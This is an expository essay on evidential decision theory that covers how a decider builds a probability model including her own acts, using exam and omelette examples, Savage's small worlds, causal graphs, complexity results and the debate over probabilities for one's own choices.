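# Building the probability distribution that evidential decision theory needs, with the decider inside it

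## What evidential decision theory asks the decider to know

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she cannot be sure what will follow from her choice. It has two main rules. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the decider, the person who faces the choice, performs the act that she would be happiest to learn she is going to perform. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she performs the act whose effects she expects to be best. The two rules give the same answer for most everyday choices, but they can give different answers when an act is a sign of something good or bad that it does not help cause.

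EDT goes back to Richard Jeffrey's 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. Skyrms writes in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990) that Jeffrey wanted a theory without causal notions for choices in which the act makes some states of the world more likely than others. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz counts avoiding causal notions as an advantage, since probabilistic independence has an exact definition while causal influence has none that everyone accepts.

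The recommendations of evidential decision theory (EDT) depend on how likely the decider thinks each outcome is, given each act she could perform. Her acts have causes, including her desires, habits and way of reasoning, and some of those causes may also affect the outcome other than through the act. A model of the world that yields the right probabilities therefore has to include her. Most discussions of EDT start with these probabilities already given.

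### The formula and a worked case

The value of an act A under EDT is

V(A) = sum over outcomes O of P(O | A) × U(O)

Here U(O) is the utility of the outcome O, a number that measures how much the decider wants it. P(O | A) is a conditional probability, her credence, or degree of belief, that O happens, supposing that she does A. The rule is to choose an act with the highest V.

In Schwarz's example, a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She gives passing a utility of 5 if she had fun instead of studying and 1 if she studied. She gives failing a utility of −2 if she had fun and −8 if she studied. Not studying therefore looks better whether she passes or fails, but she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't.

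Those two percentages can come out of a larger table. Suppose she also has a credence of 0.6 that she will study. Her credences in the four combinations of act and result are then:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Don't study | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

A table like this is a joint distribution, an assignment of probabilities to every combination of values of some variables. She gets a conditional probability from it by dividing a cell by its row total: P(pass | study) = 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9, and P(pass | don't study) = 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.2. Then

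V(study) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1

V(don't study) = 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

and she studies. Had she ignored the rows and used her overall credence in passing, 0.62, for both acts, she would have got −2.42 for studying and 2.34 for not studying, which is the mistake in her first thought.

The 0.6 in the table did not affect the answer. If her credence that she will study were 0.1, the cells would read 0.09, 0.01, 0.18 and 0.72, and the same divisions would still give 0.9 and 0.2. Jeffrey makes the general point in *Decision* that the probabilities of states given acts, together with the desirabilities, are enough to settle the choice. He adds that in an ordinary decision those conditional probabilities stay fixed while the probabilities of the acts change during deliberation. The probabilities of acts given states do change. P(study | pass) falls from about 0.87 in the table above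 to about 0.33 in the revised one, but EDT does not use it.

Strictly, a decider can follow EDT without any joint distribution. Schwarz's student has her 0.9 and 0.2 without deriving them from one. Such numbers usually come from a joint distribution because most of what a person knows is partial information about how several things are related, not statements of the form "if I do this, that has such a chance". A joint distribution combines this information and keeps the resulting numbers from contradicting one another. Dividing by the row total gives no answer when that total is zero.

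### Acts as propositions

The row totals in the table are probabilities of the student's own acts. The theory that preceded Jeffrey's has no such probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) begins with a set of states of the world, which in practice belong to a simplified model or "small world", and a set of consequences. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, and only the states have probabilities.

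To put the exam into this form, the student needs states that her studying does not influence. She could use "I would pass either way", "I would pass only if I studied" and "I would fail either way", with credences 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Studying is the function that maps the first two states to a pass without fun and the third to a failure without fun. The expected utilities are 0.1 and −0.6, as before. They agree with EDT here because the only link between studying and passing is the effect of studying on passing.

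Jeffrey treats acts as propositions. To choose is to make a proposition true, such as "I study tonight", and that proposition has a probability just as "it rains tonight" does. In *Decision*, he reaches this view by considering someone who prefers earning $1,000 by work to getting it by theft. The money alone does not determine how good the outcome is for her, so he splits each state of nature into one in which she works and one in which she steals. Every point in the space of possibilities then specifies both what the decider does and the state of the rest of nature. Jeffrey calls this a naturalistic view of the decision-maker. Before deciding, she has a prior distribution P over the whole space, and each act A has a corresponding distribution P( · | A), which is her prior revised by supposing that A is true. The desirability of A is her expected utility under P( · | A).

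Savage's framework has no counterpart to this step because, as Skyrms points out, it contains no probabilities of states conditional on acts. Putting everything in one space also helps with sequences of choices. Skyrms observes that the same choice may count as a consequence at one time, an act at another and later part of the state of the world. Tomorrow's studying, for example, is something to predict tonight and a settled fact on the day of the exam.

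The single space of propositions does not mark which ones are acts. The biographical entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* describes him as leaving the distinctions between acts, states and consequences to be drawn when the theory is applied, and Skyrms notes that picking out the propositions within the agent's power takes causal judgment. So EDT involves some causal thinking before anyone calculates expected utilities. Philosophers have long disputed whether a decider can sensibly have a probability for an act she is still deciding on.

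### Causal decision theory and causal graphs

CDT uses the same sum, but with a causal probability in place of the conditional one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. One common version uses P(O | do(A)) instead of EDT's P(O | A). *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) describes P(O | do(A)) as the probability of O given that someone makes A happen by an intervention, which cuts A off from all its usual causes. To compute it, the decider needs a causal graph, a diagram of variables in which each arrow stands for a direct causal influence and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point.

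The exam table can serve again. Suppose the student is unsure whether she has a flair for the subject and puts the chance at one half. Flair makes the work enjoyable: she would study with probability 0.9 if she had it and 0.3 if she lacked it. It also helps in the exam itself, so that her chances of passing are these:

| | If she studies | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| With flair | 1.0 | 0.9 |
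| Without flair | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The graph has arrows from flair to studying, from flair to passing, and from studying to passing. Flair is a confounder, a factor that influences both the act and the outcome. The probability of any full combination is a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

P(flair) × P(study | flair) × P(pass | flair, study)

If she multiplies this out and sums over flair, she gets the same four cells as in the earlier table, so EDT still recommends studying, with an expected utility of 0.1 against −0.6 for not studying.

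To calculate the causal probabilities, she drops the middle factor. *Causal decision theories*, an online exposition, describes this as ignoring the act's "ordinary parent nodes", so that only what lies downstream of the act can change. Her credence in flair stays at 0.5 whatever she does, so P(pass | do(study)) = 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and P(pass | do(don't study)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Studying is now worth −0.8 and not studying 1.5, so CDT recommends that she stay out and enjoy herself.

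Both calculations use the same joint distribution over acts and results. The rules diverge because part of the 0.9 comes from what studying indicates about her flair. If she learned that she studies, she would raise her credence that she has flair from 0.5 to 0.75. The Stanford entry uses "auspicious" for an act that is evidence of a good result and "efficacious" for an act that helps cause one.

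If she found out whether she had the flair, EDT and CDT would agree that she should not study. With flair, EDT gives 1 for studying and 4.3 for not studying. Without it, the values are −2.6 and −1.3. Vassend describes the more sophisticated versions of EDT as, in effect, holding confounders fixed in this way. A decider may not always be able to do this, since the confounder may be a fact about her that she cannot find out.

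### What it takes to include the decider

The model has to contain more than the decider's acts. It must include her desires when a desire to do something is evidence of whatever caused that desire, and her decision rule when someone has predicted her choice by studying how she reasons. If other people reason as she does, her choice is evidence about theirs, so the model needs some measure of the similarity. The model is also part of the decider, because it consists of her credences. Those credences help produce her act, so a complete description of the world would include the model itself.

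Jeffrey's framework can represent all of this. *The Logic of Decision* builds on mathematical work by Ethan Bolker, and the online essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* recommends the resulting Jeffrey–Bolker framework because its propositions can include both "I will pick up the pen" and "I will have credence x in Y at time t". The framework does not, however, supply probabilities for these propositions.

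Whether the numbers are right depends on what people mean by "the probability of passing if she studies". They may mean a frequency. If 90 of the 100 students who studied last year passed, that is a fact about those students, whether or not anyone counted them. They may mean the student's credence, which is a fact about her. Or they may mean an accurate credence, one that fits the world. A common test of fit is calibration. A person is well calibrated if, for example, about nine in ten of the things she is 90% sure of turn out true.

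The probabilities in EDT's formula are credences, which the philosopher Brad Armendt, setting out Jeffrey's version, describes as the agent's subjective conditional probabilities. A frequency is only evidence for setting them, and the student may well know things about herself that the pass list leaves out. The formula also doesn't require credences to be accurate. If the student were convinced for no good reason that studying ruins her memory, she could follow EDT correctly and fail the exam. So when EDT seems to give bad advice in an example, the rule may be at fault, but it may also be that someone used a population frequency in place of a credence, or that the credence was poor to begin with.

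### Two views of what a decision theory takes in

In a 2013 debate on an internet forum, the participants misunderstood each other for some time about what EDT would recommend to a doctor who had a set of HIV treatment records. One of them suggested that they were working with two views of what a decision theory is. On the first view, it takes in a description of a problem and returns an act. On the second, it needs a finished model as input, and building that model is not part of the theory. Another participant held the second view, on the grounds that the definition of EDT includes P(O | A) but no method for estimating it.

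The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents the subject as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which beliefs are reasonable in a given situation. Jeffrey similarly treats the theory as a logic, a framework for checking whether a person's judgments are consistent. He holds that one can understand it without knowing how to tell which probabilities would suit that person's situation.

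Vassend thinks the position is untenable. He argues first that if evidential and causal theorists may justify their probabilities in any way they like, the difference between the theories disappears, since an evidentialist could always adopt the causalist's figures. He also argues that people often lack precise probabilities and have to decide by inference, and that a complete theory of rational action should explain why one act is more rational than another. The first argument is a serious objection when the decider has only two probabilities and no account of where they came from. It is weaker when she has a full joint distribution. The student with the flair table, for example, cannot set P(pass | study) to 0.8, because her other credences already commit her to 0.9.

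The forum participant who drew the distinction accepted that one could hold the finished-model view but doubted that it was much use in practice, because most of a course in decision analysis is spent learning to turn descriptions into models, and the mathematics afterwards is simple by comparison. The student's multiplication took two lines and would not have prompted her to ask whether she had a flair for the subject.

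## Savage's omelette: small models, full models and why the model is taken as given

Before anyone can put numbers into a model, someone has to decide what the model will contain. The best-known small example comes from Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, the revised edition of his 1954 book. A cook takes over an omelette that someone else has started. Five good eggs are already in the bowl and a sixth lies beside it, unbroken. The cook must use the sixth egg in this omelette or waste it. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to look at it first, or throw it away. Savage sets out what would happen in each case:

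| | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Savage gives no numbers, so suppose the cook's utilities are 6 and 0 in the first row, 5.5 and 4.5 in the second, and 4.5 and 5 in the third. If p is her credence that the egg is good, the bowl is worth 6p, the saucer 4.5 + p, and throwing the egg away 5 − 0.5p. The bowl is best when p is above 0.9, the saucer when p is between 1/3 and 0.9, and throwing the egg away when p is below 1/3.

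Savage answers two objections to the table. The first is that the cook may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette. In that case she can use four states instead of two, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. The second is that she may face a further choice if the omelette goes wrong. Savage replies that the list of acts should have included "break into the bowl, and have toast if that fails" or "break into the bowl, and take the family to a restaurant if that fails". An act is then a plan that covers every contingency, and the cook decides on it once.

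Both repairs add facts about breakfast but leave out the cook, and every row still uses the same p. In EDT, the probability of a good egg can differ between rows. Suppose she knows from past mornings that the eggs she breaks into a saucer are rotten more often than the ones she breaks into the bowl. She has never worked out that this is because she reaches for the saucer when an egg feels oddly light. Suppose also, ignoring the option of throwing the egg away, that her credence is 0.4 that she will use the bowl and 0.6 that she will use the saucer, with P(good | bowl) = 0.95 and P(good | saucer) = 0.7. Her overall credence in a good egg is then 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.8. If both rows use 0.8, the saucer has the higher expected utility, 5.3 against 4.8. If each row uses its own conditional probability, the bowl has the higher expected utility, 5.7 against 5.2.

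So EDT appears to recommend carelessness, because taking care is evidence that the egg is bad. If she asked herself whether this egg felt light, her credence that it is good would depend on the answer and no longer on her act, but this requires her to think of the question.

### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage calls whatever the person is concerned about "the world", and a state of the world is a description of it that leaves out nothing relevant. She decides how much to include. If she cares about the one brown egg in a dozen, she can use a world with two states, in which that egg is good or rotten, or a world of the whole dozen with 2^12 = 4,096 states. "The brown egg is rotten" is a complete state of the smaller world and covers 2,048 states of the larger. A small world groups together states that a larger one distinguishes, but it still covers all of them.

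Savage thinks that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. He considers taking the entire history of the universe as the world once and for all, but his most serious objection is that this is too vague a description. He also values small worlds for their simplicity.

His theory has a similar extreme for acts. If every choice is a plan, and choosing one plan may affect later ones, a person ultimately has a single decision to make, which is how to live. She would have to compare every policy for the rest of her life, in full detail, under every way the world might be. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because people can do nothing remotely like it. He doubted that anyone could plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. People instead isolate a problem small enough to think through. He could not formulate rules for doing this and suspected that no complete rules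 exist, but he thought that people agree fairly well in practice.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, takes these remarks to mean that Savage restricted his theory to small worlds. This is a little stronger than what Savage wrote. He was ridiculing the attempt to plan everything in advance, and he went on to use the grand world, his name for the full one, to analyse small ones. But Binmore also has an argument that does not depend on Savage's wording. Savage's theory requires consistent beliefs, and Binmore thinks people reach them by comparing their gut feelings about what they would believe after each possible piece of news, then adjusting those feelings until they are consistent. They can only do this where they can go through the possible news beforehand. If news arrives whose implications a person has never explored, she may do better to think again than to update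 mechanically.

News about oneself is often of this sort. The cook can consider in advance what she would think if the egg smelled bad, but it is harder for her to consider what she would think after deliberating, because she has to deliberate to find out.

### When a small model gives the right answer

Savage tried to say when a small world is good enough. In his example, Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep it. The value of each option to Jones depends on events he is uncertain about, even though the three look like definite outcomes. The convertible will make up for its fragility only if he gets the long holiday he hopes for somewhere warm. If illness in the family is about to cost him money, he would rather have no car. Savage therefore defines a consequence in a small world as an act with uncertain results in the grand world.

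This can distort the probabilities. Suppose Jones's employer may post him to the south, and he puts the chance at 0.5. He values the convertible at 3 more than the cash if he goes south and 1 more if he stays, so 2 more on average. Savage derives the probability that someone would infer from Jones's choices among small-world bets with these prizes:

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

B is the event Jones bets on, here the posting. E is an expected value in the grand world, and h and g are the grand-world utilities of the better and the worse prize. For Jones, Q(B) = 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75, although his actual credence is 0.5.

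He can still rank his bets correctly in the small world if he uses a probability of 0.75, but not if he uses his real credence together with the car's average value. If one bet gives him the convertible when he goes south and cash otherwise, and another gives him cash when he goes south and the convertible otherwise, the bets are worth 1.5 and 0.5 more than cash for certain. With a probability of 0.5 and a value of 2, both come out at 1, and he seems to have no reason to prefer either.

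Savage's condition for avoiding the distortion is that the difference in value between the prizes does not depend on the event. Lottery draws normally meet it, because the number drawn affects a person's life only through the prize. He thought people were unlikely to be misled in practice, but admitted he had no usable test, since checking the condition seems to require "taking the grand world much too seriously". Facts about the decider are much less likely than lottery draws to meet the condition. A taste for risk, for example, may affect both whether the cook uses the bowl and how much she would mind losing five eggs.

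Jeffrey's framework avoids the problem by giving each combination of act and state its own value:

V(A) = sum over states S of P(S | A) × V(A and S)

The result is the same however finely one divides the states, as long as each coarse value is the right average of the finer ones. For example, the cook values breaking a rotten egg into the bowl at 0. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that it ruins everything, which she values at −1, and a 20% chance of an edible but odd omelette, which she values at 4, then 0 is the right average, because 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0. But if she had never considered the odd omelette, she would have written −1, and breaking the egg into the bowl would have looked worse than it should.

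In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), the philosopher James Joyce holds, roughly, that a small-world choice is sound to the extent that the decider can expect to make the same choice after refining the problem. According to Stern's *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), Joyce also objected that David Lewis's version of CDT does not apply to the small-world decisions people face in real life. To fix this, Stern restates Lewis's theory with causal models.

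Joyce's test seems right, but to apply it the decider needs an opinion about a model she hasn't built. She may have one about ordinary details, as a cook who has made hundreds of omelettes can be fairly sure that the colour of the bowl won't matter. Her first calculation, with 0.8 in both rows, still fails the test because the connection between her habits and the egg reversed the verdict, and she would not have found that connection by adding more detail about eggs.

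### Counting the full model

Suppose the cook tries to list everything that might matter: whether the egg is rotten, whether the box is past its date, whether the egg feels light, whether one bad egg spoils six, whether she is in a hurry, whether she is cautious by habit, whether there is bread for toast, whether the café is open, whether her family will mind waiting, and whether she will use the bowl. These ten yes-or-no questions have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of answers. A joint distribution gives each combination a probability. The probabilities add up to 1, so the last follows from the rest and she needs 1,023 numbers. In general, n questions need 2^n − 1 numbers, so 30 questions need 1,073,741,823.

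Gilbert Harman used this growth in his 1986 book *Change in View* to argue that people cannot in general reason by updating probabilities. To be ready to revise her view of a proposition whatever she learns about ten yes-or-no questions, a person needs a probability for the proposition together with each combination of answers. That takes over a thousand numbers, and thirty questions would take over a billion. Harman concluded that people mostly have to accept or reject things outright.

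A follower of Jeffrey need not claim that anyone has all these numbers. According to *Decision*, a person may have definite probabilities for some propositions and none for others, just as she may believe some things and have no opinion on the rest. This helps the cook if she happens to have opinions about the right propositions, but it doesn't help her work out P(good | saucer) from everything else she knows.

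Causal graphs reduce the count far more. In a graph, each variable needs a probability for each combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. If every variable is yes-or-no and has at most three parents, each needs at most 2^3 = 8 numbers, so 30 variables need at most 240. The arrows can't form a loop, so one variable must have no parents, another at most one and a third at most two. This lowers the maximum to 223.

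To get this saving, the decider has to make judgments about independence. If the 30 variables are ordered so that arrows only run forwards, there are 435 possible arrows, and a limit of three parents per variable allows at most 84 of them. By leaving out the other 351 or more, the decider assumes that once she knows a variable's parents, she can learn nothing more about it from the other earlier variables. These judgments are easy to get wrong. For example, the cook's cautious habits may affect the date on the egg box, since cautious people may check dates when they shop, but a decider could easily leave out that arrow.

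The limit of three parents is hardest to defend for her own act, because a person's decision can depend on anything she takes into account, while whether the café is open depends on only a few things. If all the other 29 variables could affect her choice in arbitrary ways, the table for her act alone would need 2^29 numbers, or 536,870,912. She might replace this table with a short rule, such as "I do whatever EDT recommends", but applying that rule requires the conditional probabilities that she was building the model to find.

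### Computing the answers and supplying the numbers

Even a decider who has the graph and all its numbers may be unable to use them. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, which are graphs of the kind just described, whether or not the arrows are read causally. A fast method that worked on every network would therefore also give fast solutions to a large family of problems for which no fast method is known.

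The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the task is to find out whether the letters can be made true or false so that every clause is satisfied. In the network, each letter is a variable that is true with probability one half. Arrows run from the letters to the clauses that contain them, and further variables combine the clauses step by step into a final variable that is true only if every clause is. The probability that this final variable is true is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. No variable needs more than three parents, so limiting the number of parents, which saved a billion numbers, does not make the calculation easy.

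Settling for a rough answer does not always help. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating conditional probabilities with a guaranteed error of less than one half is also NP-hard, even though this is barely better than always answering 0.5. Someone with a fast method of this kind could estimate the probability that the first letter is true, given that all the clauses hold. If the puzzle has a solution, an estimate of one half or more means that some solution makes the letter true, and a lower estimate means that some solution makes it false. She could fix that letter, repeat the process for each remaining letter, and then check whether the complete assignment satisfies every clause.

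Both theorems concern the worst case. Fast methods exist for networks shaped like trees, and simulation gives good estimates when the condition is not too improbable. The simulation runs the network many times, keeps the runs in which the cook uses the saucer, and counts the good eggs. But the cook also has to condition on everything else she knows, and the more she knows, the fewer runs will match it.

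Someone also has to supply the probabilities, unless the decider uses a universal prior, which gives every computable world a probability by a fixed formula. In the 1980s and early 1990s David Heckerman and his colleagues built Pathfinder, a program to help pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. According to textbook accounts, the Bayesian-network version had more than 60 diseases, about 100 findings and some 14,000 probabilities; choosing the variables took 8 hours, drawing the network took 35 hours, and assessing the probabilities took 40 hours, or about ten seconds each. The assessment went this fast partly because Heckerman's method let the expert give one set of probabilities for a group of diseases that a finding did not help to tell apart.

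Pathfinder suggests that Harman's billion numbers need not stop anyone from building a useful model of a limited subject. It gives less reason to expect the same for models that contain the decider. The expert was describing other people's lymph nodes, and his opinion did not affect their condition. He could also draw on many earlier patients. When the cook estimates how likely she is to use the saucer, she has only her own past mornings to go by, and the estimate may affect what she does.

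### Why analyses start with a finished model

So it is understandable that writers on EDT usually state the probabilities without further explanation. Three defences of this practice are worth testing.

#### The preferences already contain the probabilities

The most ambitious defence uses representation theorems, which show that if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility with a particular probability distribution and utility function. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, trace the approach to Frank Ramsey, who proposed in a 1926 essay to derive a person's degrees of belief from her decisions. If such a theorem applies to the cook, she doesn't need to build a model, because her preferences already determine one.

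Savage's conditions are demanding. A person must prefer one of any two acts or be indifferent between them, and any assignment of consequences to states counts as an act. His proof also assumes that every consequence has a constant act, which brings it about in every state. In Gaifman and Liu's example, a traveller finds at the airport that her flight has been cancelled, but the assumption requires her to evaluate an act by which she still arrives by plane. They prove that two constant acts of unequal value are enough for a theory restricted to acts with finitely many possible consequences. This removes many of the unrealistic acts, but the traveller must still have a complete ranking of the rest.

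In the framework of Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, the decider ranks propositions, including propositions about her own acts. *Decision* ties this ranking to probabilities. If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" lies between theirs, and its position depends on how likely A is compared with B. The cook valued using the bowl at 5.7 and the saucer at 5.2. If the news that she will use one or the other has a desirability of 5.4, her probability of using the bowl, given that she uses one of them, must be (5.4 − 5.2) / (5.7 − 5.2) = 0.4.

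The result is elegant, but it does not help her arrive at 0.4, because she already needs some idea of which act she will perform to know how welcome that piece of news is. The ranking is also much larger than the model. Her ten questions have 1,024 combinations of answers and therefore 2^1024 different propositions, a number with 309 digits. The theorem assumes that she has ranked all of these and many more, since it needs propositions that she can divide without end.

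The ranking also doesn't always fix the probabilities. We can multiply the probability of each combination of act and egg by 0.46 + 0.1 × its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor. The new numbers still form a probability distribution and every proposition keeps its place in the ranking, but the chance of a rotten egg given the bowl falls from 5% to about 2.2%. Bolker's theorem yields unique probabilities only if the desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. Joyce gets uniqueness by starting with a second ranking, which orders propositions by how likely the decider thinks they are. This is reasonable, but it makes the decider's beliefs one of the inputs.

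Even where the theorem yields unique probabilities, they may be bad ones. Binmore mentions gamblers who bet consistently at roulette on a feeling of luck, and so reveal probabilities that differ from the wheel's. The representation theorems justify modelling the decider with a probability distribution and a utility function, but someone still has to explain where a particular distribution came from. Omitting that explanation is worse when the model includes the decider, because the distribution she must already have then includes a forecast of her own choice.

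#### A standard need not be a procedure

A more modest defence is that EDT is a standard for judging choices and need not be a method for making them. Savage says he mainly wants to use his postulates to "police my own decisions for consistency", and he compares them to logic. A perfectly logical person would know the ten-thousandth digit of π. Nobody can list everything that follows from their beliefs, but people still have reason to remove a contradiction when they find one.

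This is a good answer to Harman and to the hardness results. Whether a choice has the highest expected utility doesn't depend on whether anyone can do the calculation in time. The cook can meet the standard by luck or habit, and if she falls short, someone else can point out where.

However, the answer assumes that there is an expected utility to find, which is less clear when the model includes the decider. Savage's ideal person has no uncertainty about anything she could work out by logic and calculation. Suppose the cook is such a person and knows her own credences, her utilities and the fact that she follows EDT. If EDT recommends one act, she can work out which one, so she will be certain that she will perform it and will give every other act probability zero. If that act is using the saucer, P(good | bowl) is zero divided by zero. The bowl then has no defined expected utility to compare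 with the saucer's, and more computing power would not supply one.

One can avoid this problem by giving up the assumption of perfect logic, leaving some chance that she slips, or defining the conditional probabilities without division, but each of these is a decision about how to build the model. The distinction between a standard and a procedure therefore protects EDT against the charge that it is impractical, but leaves open whether EDT gives any answer to a decider who knows this much about herself.

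#### Agreed numbers isolate the disagreement

The remaining defence, which most authors seem to rely on, if only tacitly, is that taking the model as given isolates the decision rule. If defenders of EDT and CDT agree on every number in an example and still recommend different acts, they must disagree about the rule. Physicists ignore friction in textbook problems for much the same reason. In the example of the student with the flair for her subject, all her credences were stated, so one could see exactly which factor CDT dropped.

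This works well as long as the stated numbers leave her choice open. They may not. *Decision* points out that authors of problems about acts as symptoms sometimes supply conditional probabilities in both directions, from act to state and from state to act. Write p for P(B | A), p′ for P(B | not A) and q for P(A | B). Then

P(A) / P(not A) = q × p′ / ((1 − q) × p)

In the original exam table, with A for studying and B for passing, p is 0.9, p′ is 0.2 and q is about 0.87. Together, these values put the odds on studying at 1.5 to 1, a credence of 0.6. Someone who holds all three fixed throughout her deliberation must therefore stay 60% confident that she will study. Jeffrey argues that such problems seem ill posed as decision problems because they give too much information.

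An author can avoid this by stating only the probabilities of states given acts, but it is harder to avoid asking whether the numbers fit the person in the story. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers leave the relation between a decider's credences and objective reality unstated. This may do little harm in a story about eggs or weather, since the reader can imagine someone with the required credences. When the act is evidence about its own causes, the required credences depend on what the decider knows about those causes, so saying that the act is evidence for her also implies something about how well she knows herself. An author who gives the cook 0.95 for the bowl and 0.7 for the saucer has already assumed that she doesn't know why she is reaching for the saucer.

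## A bet on one's own choice: whether a decider can have probabilities for her own acts

Suppose a decider has to choose between act A, which is worth 100 to her, and act B, which is worth 90. Before she chooses, someone offers her a bet that costs 5 and returns 20 if she does B. With the bet, B is worth 90 − 5 + 20 = 105 and A is worth 100 − 5 = 95. Without it, the best she can get is 100. So she takes the bet and does B.

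Bets are a standard way to measure credences. The betting rate is the price divided by the return, here 5/20, and someone who wants the highest expected payoff will buy a bet on rain at this rate if her credence in rain is above 0.25. But the decider's purchase doesn't show that her credence in B was above 0.25. She may have been almost sure that she would do A until the offer came. She accepts a bet on B if its net gain is more than 10, whatever the betting rate. She would refuse a bet that cost 2 and returned 8, though the rate is the same, because B would be worth only 96. She would accept one that cost 85 and returned 100, a rate of 0.85, because B would again be worth 105.

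Wolfgang Spohn made this point in 1977 and concluded that a person has no probabilities for the acts she is choosing among. Isaac Levi reached the same conclusion by a different argument and gave it the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". If they are right, EDT has a problem, because the usual definition of P(O | A) divides by P(A), the probability of the act.

### A weak thesis and a strong one

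In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz separates two claims. On the weak thesis, a decider does not give probability 0 or 1 to any option she is choosing among. On the strong thesis, she gives these options no probabilities at all. Jeffrey accepted a version of the weak thesis, while Spohn and Levi are the main defenders of the strong one.

The strong thesis concerns only the choice a person is making now. Levi allows her to predict her later choices just as she would predict a stranger's. But the thesis also affects her credences about other things. If an event E is more likely given A than given not-A, then

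P(A) = (P(E) − P(E | not A)) / (P(E | A) − P(E | not A))

The student who was deciding whether to study for her exam had a credence of 0.62 that she would pass, 0.9 given that she studied and 0.2 given that she didn't. The formula gives (0.62 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.6, which was her credence that she would study. If she cannot have a credence that she will study while she is still deliberating, she cannot have an unconditional credence that she will pass either, though she can keep the two conditional credences.

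Levi treats the act and the bet as a single choice among four combinations. Suppose someone offers the first decider a bet on A that costs 20 and returns 20. Doing A with the bet is worth 100 and doing B without it is worth 90, so she loses nothing by buying the bet and doing A. She would therefore pay up to the full return. Her betting rate for A is then 1, and if betting rates are credences, she is certain that she will do A. By the weak thesis, B is then not among her options. The same reasoning eliminates every option except the best, which leaves a decision rule nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by giving up act probabilities.

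Rabinowicz finds a gap in each argument. Spohn's decider must be certain that she will do B if she takes the bet, since otherwise the risk of losing 5 might deter her. To be that certain, she has to be sure of her own rationality, and if she can also work out which act is rational, she violates the weak thesis. A more cautious version of the argument assumes only that the offer makes B more likely in her eyes, so that the bet changes the credence it was meant to measure. But a bet on what she will do next week can change her credence in the same way, and Levi wants to keep credences of that sort. Rabinowicz objects to Levi's argument that being willing to buy a bet together with doing A is different from being willing to buy the bet. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be ready to change lanes and accelerate, but she won't accelerate if she doubts that she will change lanes.

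Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that his decider has no such doubts. Buying the bet and doing A is one of her options, so she believes that if she chooses it she will carry it out. To consider the bet separately, she would have to regard the act as outside her control, and then she would not be deliberating about it. Levi doesn't think act probabilities are incoherent, but he argues that if she uses them to calculate expected values, her rule of choice has nothing to rule out, and if she doesn't, they serve no purpose.

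Levi describes his scenario correctly, but his conclusion depends on equating a credence with the price someone would pay for a bet she can make sure of winning. Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating person has no betting rates for her options and concludes that credences are not always betting rates. This seems the better conclusion. The offer of a bet on a horse can also change a person's credence, because she may suspect that the bookmaker knows something, but that doesn't mean she had no credence before.

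Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would reveal the credence without changing it. The decider commits to a price before she knows whether she will have to buy or sell the bet. If her credence in B is 0.3 and the bet pays 20 if she does B, it is worth 6 to her. At a price of 5 she expects to gain 1 if she buys and lose 1 if she sells, while at 6 she expects to break even either way. If she has no idea which it will be and judges the deal by the worse case, she will accept only a price of 6. The commitment gives her no reason to do B or to avoid it. Rabinowicz admits that hardly anyone is ever so completely ignorant of which side she will have to take.

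### Whether act probabilities do any work

Spohn also gives a simpler argument, which he thinks explains the thesis's appeal. A person chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is, so there is no point in giving her probabilities for her acts. EDT fits this description, since the student's credence that she would study did not affect the expected utilities of her options.

Rabinowicz replies that this is no reason to discard a credence that she formed earlier on good evidence, if it does no harm. It may even help her spend less time on an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose. He also thinks that act probabilities explain why some deliberation never settles. In the story "Death in Damascus", a traveller can go to one of two places, and Death, who is good at predicting people, is waiting in one of them. The more she leans towards one place, the more likely she thinks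 it is that Death is there, so she starts to lean towards the other. Neither choice is ratifiable, because neither still looks best when she supposes that she has decided on it. Spohn answers, as Rabinowicz reports, that explaining deliberation this way turns decision theory into a theory of how people deliberate, which is a different subject.

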